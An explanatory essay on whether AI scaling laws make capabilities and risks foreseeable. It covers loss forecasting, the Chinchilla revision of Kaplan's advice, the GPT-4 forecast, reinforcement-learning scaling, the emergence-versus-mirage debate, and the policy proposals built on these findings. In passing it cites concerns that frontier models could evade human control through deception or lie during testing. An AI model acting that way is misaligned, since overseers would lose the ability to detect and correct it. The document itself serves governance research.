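# Predictability and surprise in AI scaling, and what governance can rest on each

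## The claim that scaling makes AI risk foreseeable

Large language models are AI systems that learn to produce text, computer code and much else by training on very large collections of writing. For several years developers improved them chiefly by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Scaling is unusual in machine learning because developers can often forecast accurately, before training a large model, how well it will predict text afterwards. Some people reason that if a model's performance is foreseeable, its dangers are too, so developers and governments can prepare for them in time.

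In *GPT-4*, its March 2023 announcement of the model, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to predict future capabilities "increasingly far in advance", which it viewed as critical for safety. The accompanying *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was more guarded. OpenAI had predicted the model's general performance well, but it conceded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

A version of the same idea sits underneath a good deal of AI policy. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, observed that governance of the most advanced models often assumes that what a model can do depends mainly on the compute and data that went into its training. (They think the assumption is getting weaker, because more and more of the improvement comes from what people do with a model afterwards.)

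### The terms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare, says the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that compute for the biggest models is growing about fivefold a year.

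Most of that arithmetic goes into one simple exercise. The model guesses the next piece of a text, and training adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) to make the next guess a little better. Training loss is the average error in these guesses over a great many words, so lower is better. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A phone keyboard does the same job on a small scale. If someone types "she put the kettle on for a cup of" and the next word is "tea", a keyboard that gave "tea" a probability of 80 percent has an error of about 0.22, while one that gave it 5 percent has an error of about 3.0. Because the average covers everything in the text, including recipes and football results as well as chemistry, no single skill has much weight in it.

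A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to training compute, model size or amount of data. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the measured points lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly the same proportion. The loss cannot keep falling at this rate forever, because even a perfect model could not predict everything people write.

Loss differs from a task score, which measures a model's success on a particular test, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly. Both differ from a dangerous capability, which is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, for instance by automating cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon.

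The last term is the most contested. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that this definition leaves out suddenness and unpredictability, although the paper's argument depends on both. Unpredictability is what matters for forecasting, so in that context an emergent ability is one that appears in larger models when extrapolation from smaller ones gave no sign of it.

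### Four inferences

With these terms in hand, the claim that scaling makes risk foreseeable comes apart into a chain of four inferences.

1. Compute predicts loss. A developer who knows how much compute and data a run will use can calculate the loss of the finished model. This fails if the trend bends, or if the large run departs from the recipe of the small ones behind the formula.
2. Loss predicts task scores. This fails if a score leaps while the loss creeps down, or if two models with the same loss do differently on the same test.
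3. Task scores predict dangerous capabilities. This fails if the test is too unlike the dangerous work, or if someone later gets more out of the model than the testers did.
4. Dangerous capabilities predict harm. This fails because harm also depends on who has access to the model, what they want, and how well their targets can defend themselves.

Evidence for one of these inferences is not evidence for the next, though the impressive success of loss prediction makes this easy to overlook. If each inference came out right nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would come out right only about two times in three. The later inferences also seem weaker than the early ones. CSET judged that predicting effects in the world from test results may be harder than predicting the test results themselves. Bengio and colleagues likewise held that real-world impacts would stay highly uncertain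 even if benchmark performance were easy to predict.

### Predictability and surprise

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) was the first full statement of the problem. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues wrote it as employees of Anthropic, which builds such models. They claimed that nobody had set out their points together with the consequences, though not that the separate points were new. Their thesis is that large models combine high predictability with high unpredictability, and they traced this combination to four features.

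They called the predictable feature "smooth general capability scaling". When model size, data and compute all increase in the right proportions, the loss falls predictably, but a shortage of any one limits the gain. Lower loss also tends to go with better average performance across many tasks. They warned, however, that smooth improvement in general does not imply smooth improvement on any particular task, and that the tasks researchers measure may not be the only ones that matter.

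Their second feature is that specific abilities can arrive abruptly. In their examples from arithmetic, exam questions and programming, performance improved little as models grew, then rose sharply. They explained how this can happen under a smooth loss curve by comparing it to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a given day because individual data points vary much more than broad averages. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might be asked to write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss hardly changes.

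The comparison shows that the two patterns are compatible, but it is weaker in other respects. A model that has learned to add keeps the ability, unlike a hot day in March, which passes. Meteorologists also have a working theory of daily weather and can forecast it some days ahead, whereas Ganguli and colleagues admitted that it was not clear when or why the jumps happen. Researchers have since argued over how much of the suddenness comes from the way tests are scored, but the basic contrast has lasted. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of research on the inner workings of models, still describes aggregate loss as predictable before training and says that extrapolation fails for individual capabilities.

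The other two features are unrelated to jumps. One is that large models accept open-ended inputs, so an ability can go unnoticed until somebody types a request that reveals it. Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated this with a task they thought no language model should perform, predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They took records from a dataset of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and gave language models the same written descriptions that an earlier study had given to human volunteers. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm built for the purpose. When the description included race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting that a defendant would reoffend was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for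 COMPAS.

The paper includes heavy caveats about the data, and nobody should read the result as a finding about courts. It matters here because nobody had designed the model to do this, and both its accuracy and its bias grew with size without any dramatic leap. The ability came as a surprise because nobody had tested for it. A developer that could perfectly forecast the results of every test it had planned would still have missed it.

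Outputs are also open-ended, so it is hard to predict what a model will write even for a fixed request. When asked to say something offensive, an Anthropic assistant listed offences by other AI systems and got several of the facts wrong. In the same study, the toxicity of generated text rose steadily with model size, so harmful properties can scale as smoothly as useful ones.

### Why predictability speeds things up

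The combination of predictability and surprise is a policy problem because each half affects the people building the models. Scaling laws "de-risk" investment, in the phrase of Ganguli and colleagues. A company can calculate how much it will cost to reach a given loss, and where some valuable output improves steadily with loss, it can also estimate the return, which most research does not allow. A search company, for example, does not need to know which queries a better model will improve, as long as it improves enough of them.

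Knowing that larger models improve in general across thousands of tasks is enough to justify spending money on them, but it is of little help to a regulator who needs to know whether the next model can break into a power station's control system. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" lists scientific curiosity and prestige as further motives for building such models. It notes that within about a year of OpenAI announcing GPT-3 in 2020, developers in China, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the United States had produced models of similar size. The paper expected more developers, larger models and strong incentives to deploy them, despite uncertainty about what the models could do.

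Their proposals follow from this diagnosis:

- Governments should give academic researchers subsidised computing power, for example through national research clouds, so that companies are not the only ones able to study large models.
- Developers should get better at red teaming, which means attacking their own models to find harmful behaviour before release, and should publish their methods. Prizes for outsiders who find flaws could help.
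- Companies should experiment with forms of oversight that give outsiders real power, such as board seats for civil society, while governments support auditing and the monitoring of deployed systems.
- Funders should pay for better evaluation tools, especially ones that search for unknown abilities instead of measuring known ones.
- Researchers should study abrupt jumps systematically: how often they occur, on what kinds of task, and whether anything gives warning of them.

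Only the study of jumps is meant to improve forecasts. The other proposals are ways to find out sooner, or cope better, when forecasts are poor. Some of the list is out of date. The case for academic computing rested partly on cost, since training a frontier model then cost between one and ten million dollars, compared with five billion to build the Large Hadron Collider. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier training run at roughly 500 million dollars, which makes a university equivalent much harder to imagine.

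### The unexpected capabilities problem

A year later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), a group of researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, turned the point into an argument for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They were concerned with highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as letting a non-expert design and synthesise a new biological or chemical weapon, or evading human control through deception. They argued that such abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release, and called this the unexpected capabilities problem.

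They gave several reasons for this. Particular abilities sometimes improve suddenly with scale. A general model might be good at too many things for anyone to test them all. And users keep finding ways to get more from a model after its release, by training it further on specialised data, connecting it to tools, or just asking it to reason step by step. This last reason goes beyond scaling, because even complete knowledge of a model at release would become outdated.

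Both papers have the same gap in their evidence, though. The sudden gains that Anderljung and colleagues cited were in skills like modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, and Ganguli and colleagues described their own examples as "relatively anodyne". The idea that a dangerous ability could arrive the same way rests on analogy. The analogy is reasonable, since nothing about adding numbers seems to make it especially prone to jumps. But a complicated task such as building a weapon draws on many skills at once, so the ability to do it might emerge more gradually than any of those skills, and neither paper settles whether it would.

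Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules must apply throughout a model's life, including during development. Many existing and proposed rules depend on the setting where an AI system is used, such as policing or critical infrastructure. But if a model's abilities are unknown, regulators cannot know who will use them, and some users may be criminals working outside any regulated sector. Unknown abilities also make it harder to safeguard a released model and to control its spread. Safeguards have to hold against abilities the developer may not know about, and if a reason to restrict the model emerges after copies have spread, it is too late to contain them.

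### Why a regulator needs warning

One might answer that none of this requires foresight. Let developers train what they like, test the finished model, and act on the result.

AI risk is hard to foresee partly because tests can't rule out a behaviour. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an explainer from the European think tank CFG, gives lying as an example. If a model lies once in a hundred tests, the testers know it can lie, but if it never lies, they know only that it didn't lie in those hundred situations.

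Timing is the larger problem. A thief can steal a model before its developer releases it, so security has to be in place as soon as there is something to steal, possibly during training. Duties to notify a regulator of a planned run, or to assess its risks beforehand, have to bind before the run starts. Anderljung and colleagues suggested such risk assessments, along with avoiding large jumps in ability between model generations, while acknowledging that both practices were in their infancy. Unpredictable abilities strengthen the case for precautions before training but also make it harder for an assessor to decide which runs need them, a difficulty they did not fully resolve. Their interim answer was to look at compute, which a developer must plan and pay for in advance. They mentioned 10^26 FLOP, perhaps more than anyone had then used on a single model.

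Preparation also takes time. OpenAI spent six months working on GPT-4's behaviour, including its refusal of forbidden requests, before releasing it. Measurement can take longer. By CSET's account, researchers did not finish designing and running trials of whether such a model helps people plan a biological attack until almost a year after that release. The trials had limitations, but they suggested that it did not. These figures give a sense of the scale, though they come from one model in 2023 and a developer in a hurry might be faster now. If safeguards take six months to build, a correct forecast made two months before the model arrives is of little use.

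## How developers predict training loss before a large run

A developer can usually afford only one attempt at a very large model, so it has to choose the model's size, the amount of data and many smaller settings in advance rather than by trial and error at full scale. Loss prediction began as a way to make these choices by testing cheap models in place of the expensive one.

### The procedure

1. The developer fixes a recipe: the architecture (the layout of the network), the mix of training text, and rules for how the other settings change as the model grows.
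2. It trains a series of small models by that recipe, lets each run finish, and measures the loss on text that it kept out of training.
3. It fits a curve to the results.
4. It puts the compute of the planned run into the formula and writes down the loss that comes out, ideally before the run begins.
5. It trains the large model and compares.

The curve is normally a power law with a constant floor. With slightly different letters, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines it as:

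L(C) = E + K / C^γ

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. K sets the height of the curve, and the exponent γ (gamma) sets how fast it falls. Strictly, only the reducible loss, the part above the floor, makes a straight line on logarithmic axes.

Suppose the floor is 1.7, a small model has a loss of 2.7, and the exponent is 0.05. The reducible part of the loss is then 1.0. Ten times the compute multiplies that part by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the total loss drops to 2.59. Ten thousand times the compute reduces that part to 0.63 and the total to 2.33. Because exponents like this one are so small, developers multiply their spending to get modest-looking gains.

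### Kaplan, Hoffmann and a costly mistake

Most of the work that made this standard practice was done at OpenAI. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was limiting performance. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40.

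"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports an exponent of 0.050 for compute. The fit has no floor, so the exponent describes how the total loss falls. The paper acknowledges that a floor must exist, and it estimates that its own formulas would contradict each other at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days of compute (a little under 10^24 FLOP), give or take a factor of ten. The largest runs today use more than a hundred times that much compute.

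Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theory of why the scaling laws held, and that without one it was hard to say when to trust the laws. They also warned, well before Ganguli and colleagues, that a smooth fall in loss might hide qualitative changes.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gave mistaken advice on how to spend a compute budget. For ten times the compute, it recommended a model about five times larger but only about twice the data. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

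Two years later a DeepMind team redid the work with more than 400 models, the largest over 16 billion parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about three times larger on about three times the data. They attributed the earlier result partly to the learning rate, which controls how much training adjusts the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run, which improves the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model, then treated losses partway through as if they came from shorter runs. Those losses were too high, which made short runs on less data look worse than they were and indirectly shifted the advice towards larger models. Many of the models Kaplan and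 colleagues trained were also very small, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave size and data a term each:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is again the floor. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because the training text is finite. A and B set the size of these added losses, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A rule of thumb for training compute is C ≈ 6ND. For each token, running the network forward takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working backwards to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

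Putting Gopher's size and data into the formula gives a penalty of about 0.05 for finite size and 0.25 for finite data. Gopher was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. A model with a quarter of the parameters and between four and five times the data uses roughly the same compute, but its penalties are 0.08 for size and 0.16 for data. Its predicted loss is 1.94, compared with 1.99 for Gopher.

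DeepMind trained that second model, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens and called it Chinchilla. It beat Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts and scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. This was a good but limited test of the advice. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales.

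The formula's published constants have held up less well than the advice to scale model size and data equally. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data and found that the constants fitted it poorly, but refitting the same formula still supported the advice. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) noted that, for Gopher's compute budget, the published formula recommends 40 billion parameters, while another of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, applied to a different dataset, recommends 73 billion.

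If a developer always divides its compute in the best way, the formula in N and D reduces to the simpler one in C, with an exponent of αβ/(α+β), or about 0.15 with the published values. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss, the part above the floor, by 30 percent. The earlier figure was 11 percent because Kaplan and colleagues measured the whole loss, which falls more slowly than the reducible part that Hoffmann and colleagues measured. The difference doesn't mean that scaling became three times as effective between 2020 and 2022, since an exponent means little without the floor that goes with it.

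*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that near-equal values of α and β also imply that the best ratio of data to parameters stays almost constant as budgets grow. The ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, though many developers now deliberately train well above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a small model trained for longer.

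### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind is OpenAI's for GPT-4. After spending two years rebuilding its training system, with GPT-3.5 as a test run, OpenAI described GPT-4 as its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict.

According to the GPT-4 Technical Report, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to smaller models trained by the same method, none of which had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured the loss on code from its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

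OpenAI then took on the harder task of predicting GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that pass those tests. OpenAI made the prediction using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It could not simply extend a line for each problem, because results on a single problem sometimes get worse with scale. But across a group of problems, the average negative logarithm of the pass rate fell roughly as a power of compute.

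That calculation needs a pass rate above zero, so it fails on any problem that a small model never solves. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

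The 15 omitted problems, out of 164, matter because the method works only where small models sometimes succeed. It has nothing to extrapolate from on tasks that small models always fail. If a large model gained an ability that its predecessors lacked completely, that ability would show up on such tasks.

The report also included a task, "hindsight neglect", on which extrapolating from earlier models would have failed. The task asks a model to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, ignoring how it turned out. It had won a prize in a competition for tests on which larger models do worse. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extending it would have predicted a decline in performance instead of the improvement that occurred.

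OpenAI added that predicting future capabilities received far too little attention as a safety matter. It planned to refine its methods and register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and it hoped others in the field would adopt the same goal. It had demonstrated predictions for only one loss and one kind of coding score, and none of the published predictions was for a dangerous capability.

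### How reliable small experiments are

A ten-thousandfold extrapolation relies heavily on the fitted curve, and the floor is the weakest part of the fit. The curve in the earlier example has a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.05. A second curve, with a floor of 2.2 and an exponent of 0.10, starts at the same loss of 2.70. After ten times the compute, the two curves predict losses of 2.591 and 2.597, a gap that the noise between two runs could easily hide. After ten thousand times the compute, they predict 2.33 and 2.40, a larger gap than the formula gives between Gopher and Chinchilla.

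Real data has the same problem. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it because the estimates of the floor varied. In a comparison of two network designs, the one that looked worse in the experiments was predicted to overtake the other eventually if each design had its own floor, but never if they shared one. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann and colleagues' formula on their own data and found a similar weakness. The formula describes the full dataset well, but when fitted only to the smaller runs, it predicts the larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute widens.

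More encouragingly, Lourie and colleagues also found that scaling laws can be reliable for small models that are tuned well. Many researchers had come to think the laws were unreliable below about 100 million parameters, which Lourie and colleagues attribute to poor tuning. Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. When the researchers tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64, a law was clear but extrapolated badly. With 256, it was accurate at the largest size they tested, 268 million parameters. Larger models are less sensitive. At 134 million parameters, 28 percent of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 8 percent at 4 million.

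The small runs need the most careful tuning, and they take little compute. If data grows in step with model size, one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. Even so, the accurate forecast in this study reached only from 34 million parameters to 268 million, a factor of about 60 in compute. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 spanned a factor more than a hundred times larger. It succeeded, but one published success is not enough to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

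### Reinforcement learning

This section has so far covered pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now use a growing share of compute for reinforcement learning afterwards. The model attempts problems, an automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) lists this later training as one reason standard scaling laws have become harder to apply directly to real decisions.

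Reinforcement learning has no next-word loss to extrapolate, so researchers track the share of problems solved. This can't rise above 100 percent, and it tends to follow an S-shaped curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used this one:

R(C) = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H / C)^s)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, M is the ceiling, H is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s is the steepness. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half followed it closely. Across three repeat runs, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02 either way.

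However, changing the numerical precision of one part of the calculation raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so the ceiling was not a fixed property of the model. Some methods that did best at low compute fell behind as compute increased, and some variants became unstable before they could be tested at length. The results were predictable partly because the researchers had looked for a recipe that behaved well.

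Khatri and colleagues made a weaker kind of prediction than OpenAI did. They forecast the second half of a run from the first half, with the same model and data, and left deriving laws that cover model size and pretraining to future work. Their test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. A developer can use such a forecast to decide whether to continue a run, but not to predict what a model not yet in training will do.

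Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such forecasts carry over to other kinds of problem. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted the S-shaped curve to the first 200 steps of each run, and also a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which is the pattern Meta reported for its Muse Spark model. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

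Both curves fitted the early data almost perfectly and were often impossible to tell apart. Afterwards the mathematics-only model stayed nearer the straight line, while the mixed model levelled off, so the straight line was too optimistic for it. Results on mathematics tests followed the forecasts well, but results on coding and planning were erratic. There was only one run of each kind, so chance may explain some of this. Still, the close fit to early data gave little help in predicting whether a plateau would come, even over a single doubling of compute.

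A better measure of performance may let developers forecast over larger increases in compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the usual score for reinforcement learning agents, the average reward per episode, does not improve smoothly. When the study rated agents on an Elo scale, as used in chess, their ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and forecasts remained accurate over increases in compute of up to a hundredfold.

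### What has to stay fixed, and what stays private

A loss forecast applies only to the training recipe it assumes. Changing the data changes how predictable the text is, and so changes the floor below which loss can't fall. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the constants also depend on how text is split into tokens. Lourie and colleagues add that models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities only if they were trained on the same data. Hoffmann and colleagues almost never repeated text in their runs, so their formula doesn't cover a developer that runs short of new data and trains on the old data many times.

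The best split of a training budget between model size and data also depends on architecture. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that produce text by refining a whole passage instead of adding one word after another. Their scaling exponents resembled those of ordinary models, but the best use of a given budget required 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. Predictions of task scores can be affected more. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that formulas linking loss to scores made about four times the error on unfamiliar model families, one of which had a new architecture.

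Developers need to tune models equally well at every size, or the loss curve will reflect differences in tuning as well as scale. Hoffmann and colleagues found that performance dropped noticeably when the learning-rate schedule was more than 25 percent longer than the training run.

A developer can keep its data and methods fixed within one project, but it has good reason to change them between generations of models, since better data and methods account for much of the improvement. The forecast therefore applies to a larger run of the current recipe, and the company may end up building a different model.

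Outsiders can seldom check these forecasts. The GPT-4 report withheld the model's size, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Its chart of the loss forecast gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers can see that GPT-4's loss falls on the curve, but they can't refit the curve, use it to predict the next model's loss, or find out how many other forecasts OpenAI made.

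## How sudden gains on a task arise under a smooth loss curve

Any one skill has little weight in the average loss. As a rough example, suppose that one word in every 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem. A model that goes from failing at addition to doing it almost perfectly might cut its loss on those words from 3.0 to 0.1, which lowers the average loss by about 0.00003. The predicted gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla was 0.05, more than a thousand times as large, so nobody would notice the new skill on a loss curve. The curve could stay smooth even if a model learned every skill suddenly, as long as it learned them at different times.

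### The early examples

Ganguli and colleagues illustrated this with three published results. In the GPT-3 family, models with under 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model was right 8 percent of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 percent. On MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25 percent, Gopher models with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60 percent. Google models that write computer programs improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, but then the share of their programs that solved the set problem rose from 6 to 13 percent between 68 and 138 billion parameters.

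The graphs have few points around the jumps. There is no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and no Gopher model between 7 and 280 billion, so performance may have climbed steadily across those gaps. The models in the programming case are closer in size, but its success rate only doubled when model size doubled, which is much less surprising than a rise from 8 percent to 80.

Wei and colleagues assembled a far larger collection of sudden gains. Typically, models do no better than guessing below a certain scale and much better above it. Many of the cases came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 tests. On its arithmetic test, GPT-3 rose above near-zero performance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23. The scale at which an ability appears therefore depends on the model family as well as the ability. On 14 of the tests,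 a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat guessing, although GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Better data or a better architecture might explain this, but nobody had run the expensive experiments needed to find out.

The most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested building a different kind of model. PaLM later beat chance with roughly eight times GPT-3's compute and without the suggested change, which showed that the developers had misjudged from GPT-3's flat results what more scale would do.

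Like some abilities, some methods work only in large models. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps improved its answers to mathematical word problems only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. One way of training models to follow instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. A developer who tried either method on small models first would probably have dropped it.

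Two of the paper's authors also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tests by hand to see which kinds were most prone to jumps. They found no clear pattern. Arithmetic and mathematics, the source of some of the earliest examples, had relatively few jumps.

### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L parts, such as the digits of a sum, and the model gets each part right with probability p. If a test gives credit only when every part is right, and the errors are independent, then

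chance of full credit = p^L

As the loss on those parts falls smoothly, p rises smoothly, because p equals e raised to the power of minus the loss. But p^L stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. This is how it looks for a task with ten steps:

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
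| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

An ordinary improvement in a model's per-step accuracy, from 0.8 to 0.95, raises its success rate on a ten-step task from 11 to 60 percent. Small tests make this gain look even more sudden. At a per-step accuracy of 0.6, a model would most likely fail every question on a 50-question test, so the ability would seem to be absent. These figures come from multiplying the accuracies of the steps together, which assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that they are not, and used the formula only as an approximation.

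"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains can come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When each answer was marked right or wrong as a whole, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. The paper also measured the token edit distance of the same answers, which is the number of tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct each one. On this measure the models improved smoothly. Tests with more questions showed that even the smallest models got more answers right than luck would explain.

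Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at a list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench that Wei had compiled by hand. More than 92 percent of the entries relied on one of two scores. Exact string match gives credit only for an answer identical to the reference answer, and multiple choice grade gives credit only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. Popular scores would probably dominate such a list anyway, although they pointed out that BIG-Bench often applies several scores to the same test. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

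Finally, they produced sudden gains on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. But when they instead counted the pictures with an error below a fixed cut-off, the graph looked much like published graphs of emergent abilities. As far as they knew, nobody had seen abrupt gains of this kind in image models before.

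The paper concludes only that some claimed emergent abilities seem to be mirages, and cautions against reading it as showing that language models cannot have real ones. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) went further in its publicity, suggesting that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities and quoting Schaeffer as saying the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

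### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a change is abrupt, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether the scoring produced it. The answers can differ. Water boils abruptly, but at a known temperature. Success on the ten-step task jumps because of the scoring, but the jump will still surprise someone who has seen only the near-zero results of small models. A score can also change gradually in a direction that nobody expected.

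### How much the scoring explains

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation before Schaeffer and colleagues developed it. On six BIG-Bench tests, they measured the loss on the correct answers alongside the usual score. Small models' loss was already improving while their score was no better than chance, which supports the mirage argument. But on the three tests with written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at about the point where the score began to rise sharply, and the scoring method alone would not explain that. The loss also did not help them predict where the jump would come.

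They also tried scores that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much of an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. The jumps remained, but this is not strong evidence against a mirage, because a score that gives partial credit can still exaggerate a small improvement. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that both BLEU and ROUGE drop sharply when the error rate per token rises only a little, for instance from 0.05 to 0.1.

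Smooth scores have their own problems. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 needs only one correction under token edit distance, but its answer is off by 7,000. The survey also notes that the graph with extra test questions has a logarithmic axis, which makes changes look gentler. Accuracy on the longer problems still rose from below 10 percent for the smaller models to nearly 100 percent for the largest.

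Multiple-choice tests show most clearly how a smooth score can mislead. Wei and colleagues found that as models grew, they gave more probability to the correct answer, but also to the wrong ones. The two probabilities diverged only at the scale where test performance rose sharply. Until then, the models may have been learning only what an answer looks like. The steady rise in the correct answer's probability before that point did not mean that the models were getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

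In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues made a similar objection to the Brier score, where lower is better. If the right answers are spread evenly across four options, a model that always answers A with complete confidence scores 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the questions, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 is no evidence of ability. Only a score below 0.75 is. Du and colleagues suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided their scores by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tests in question, and the jump is still present under the Brier score.

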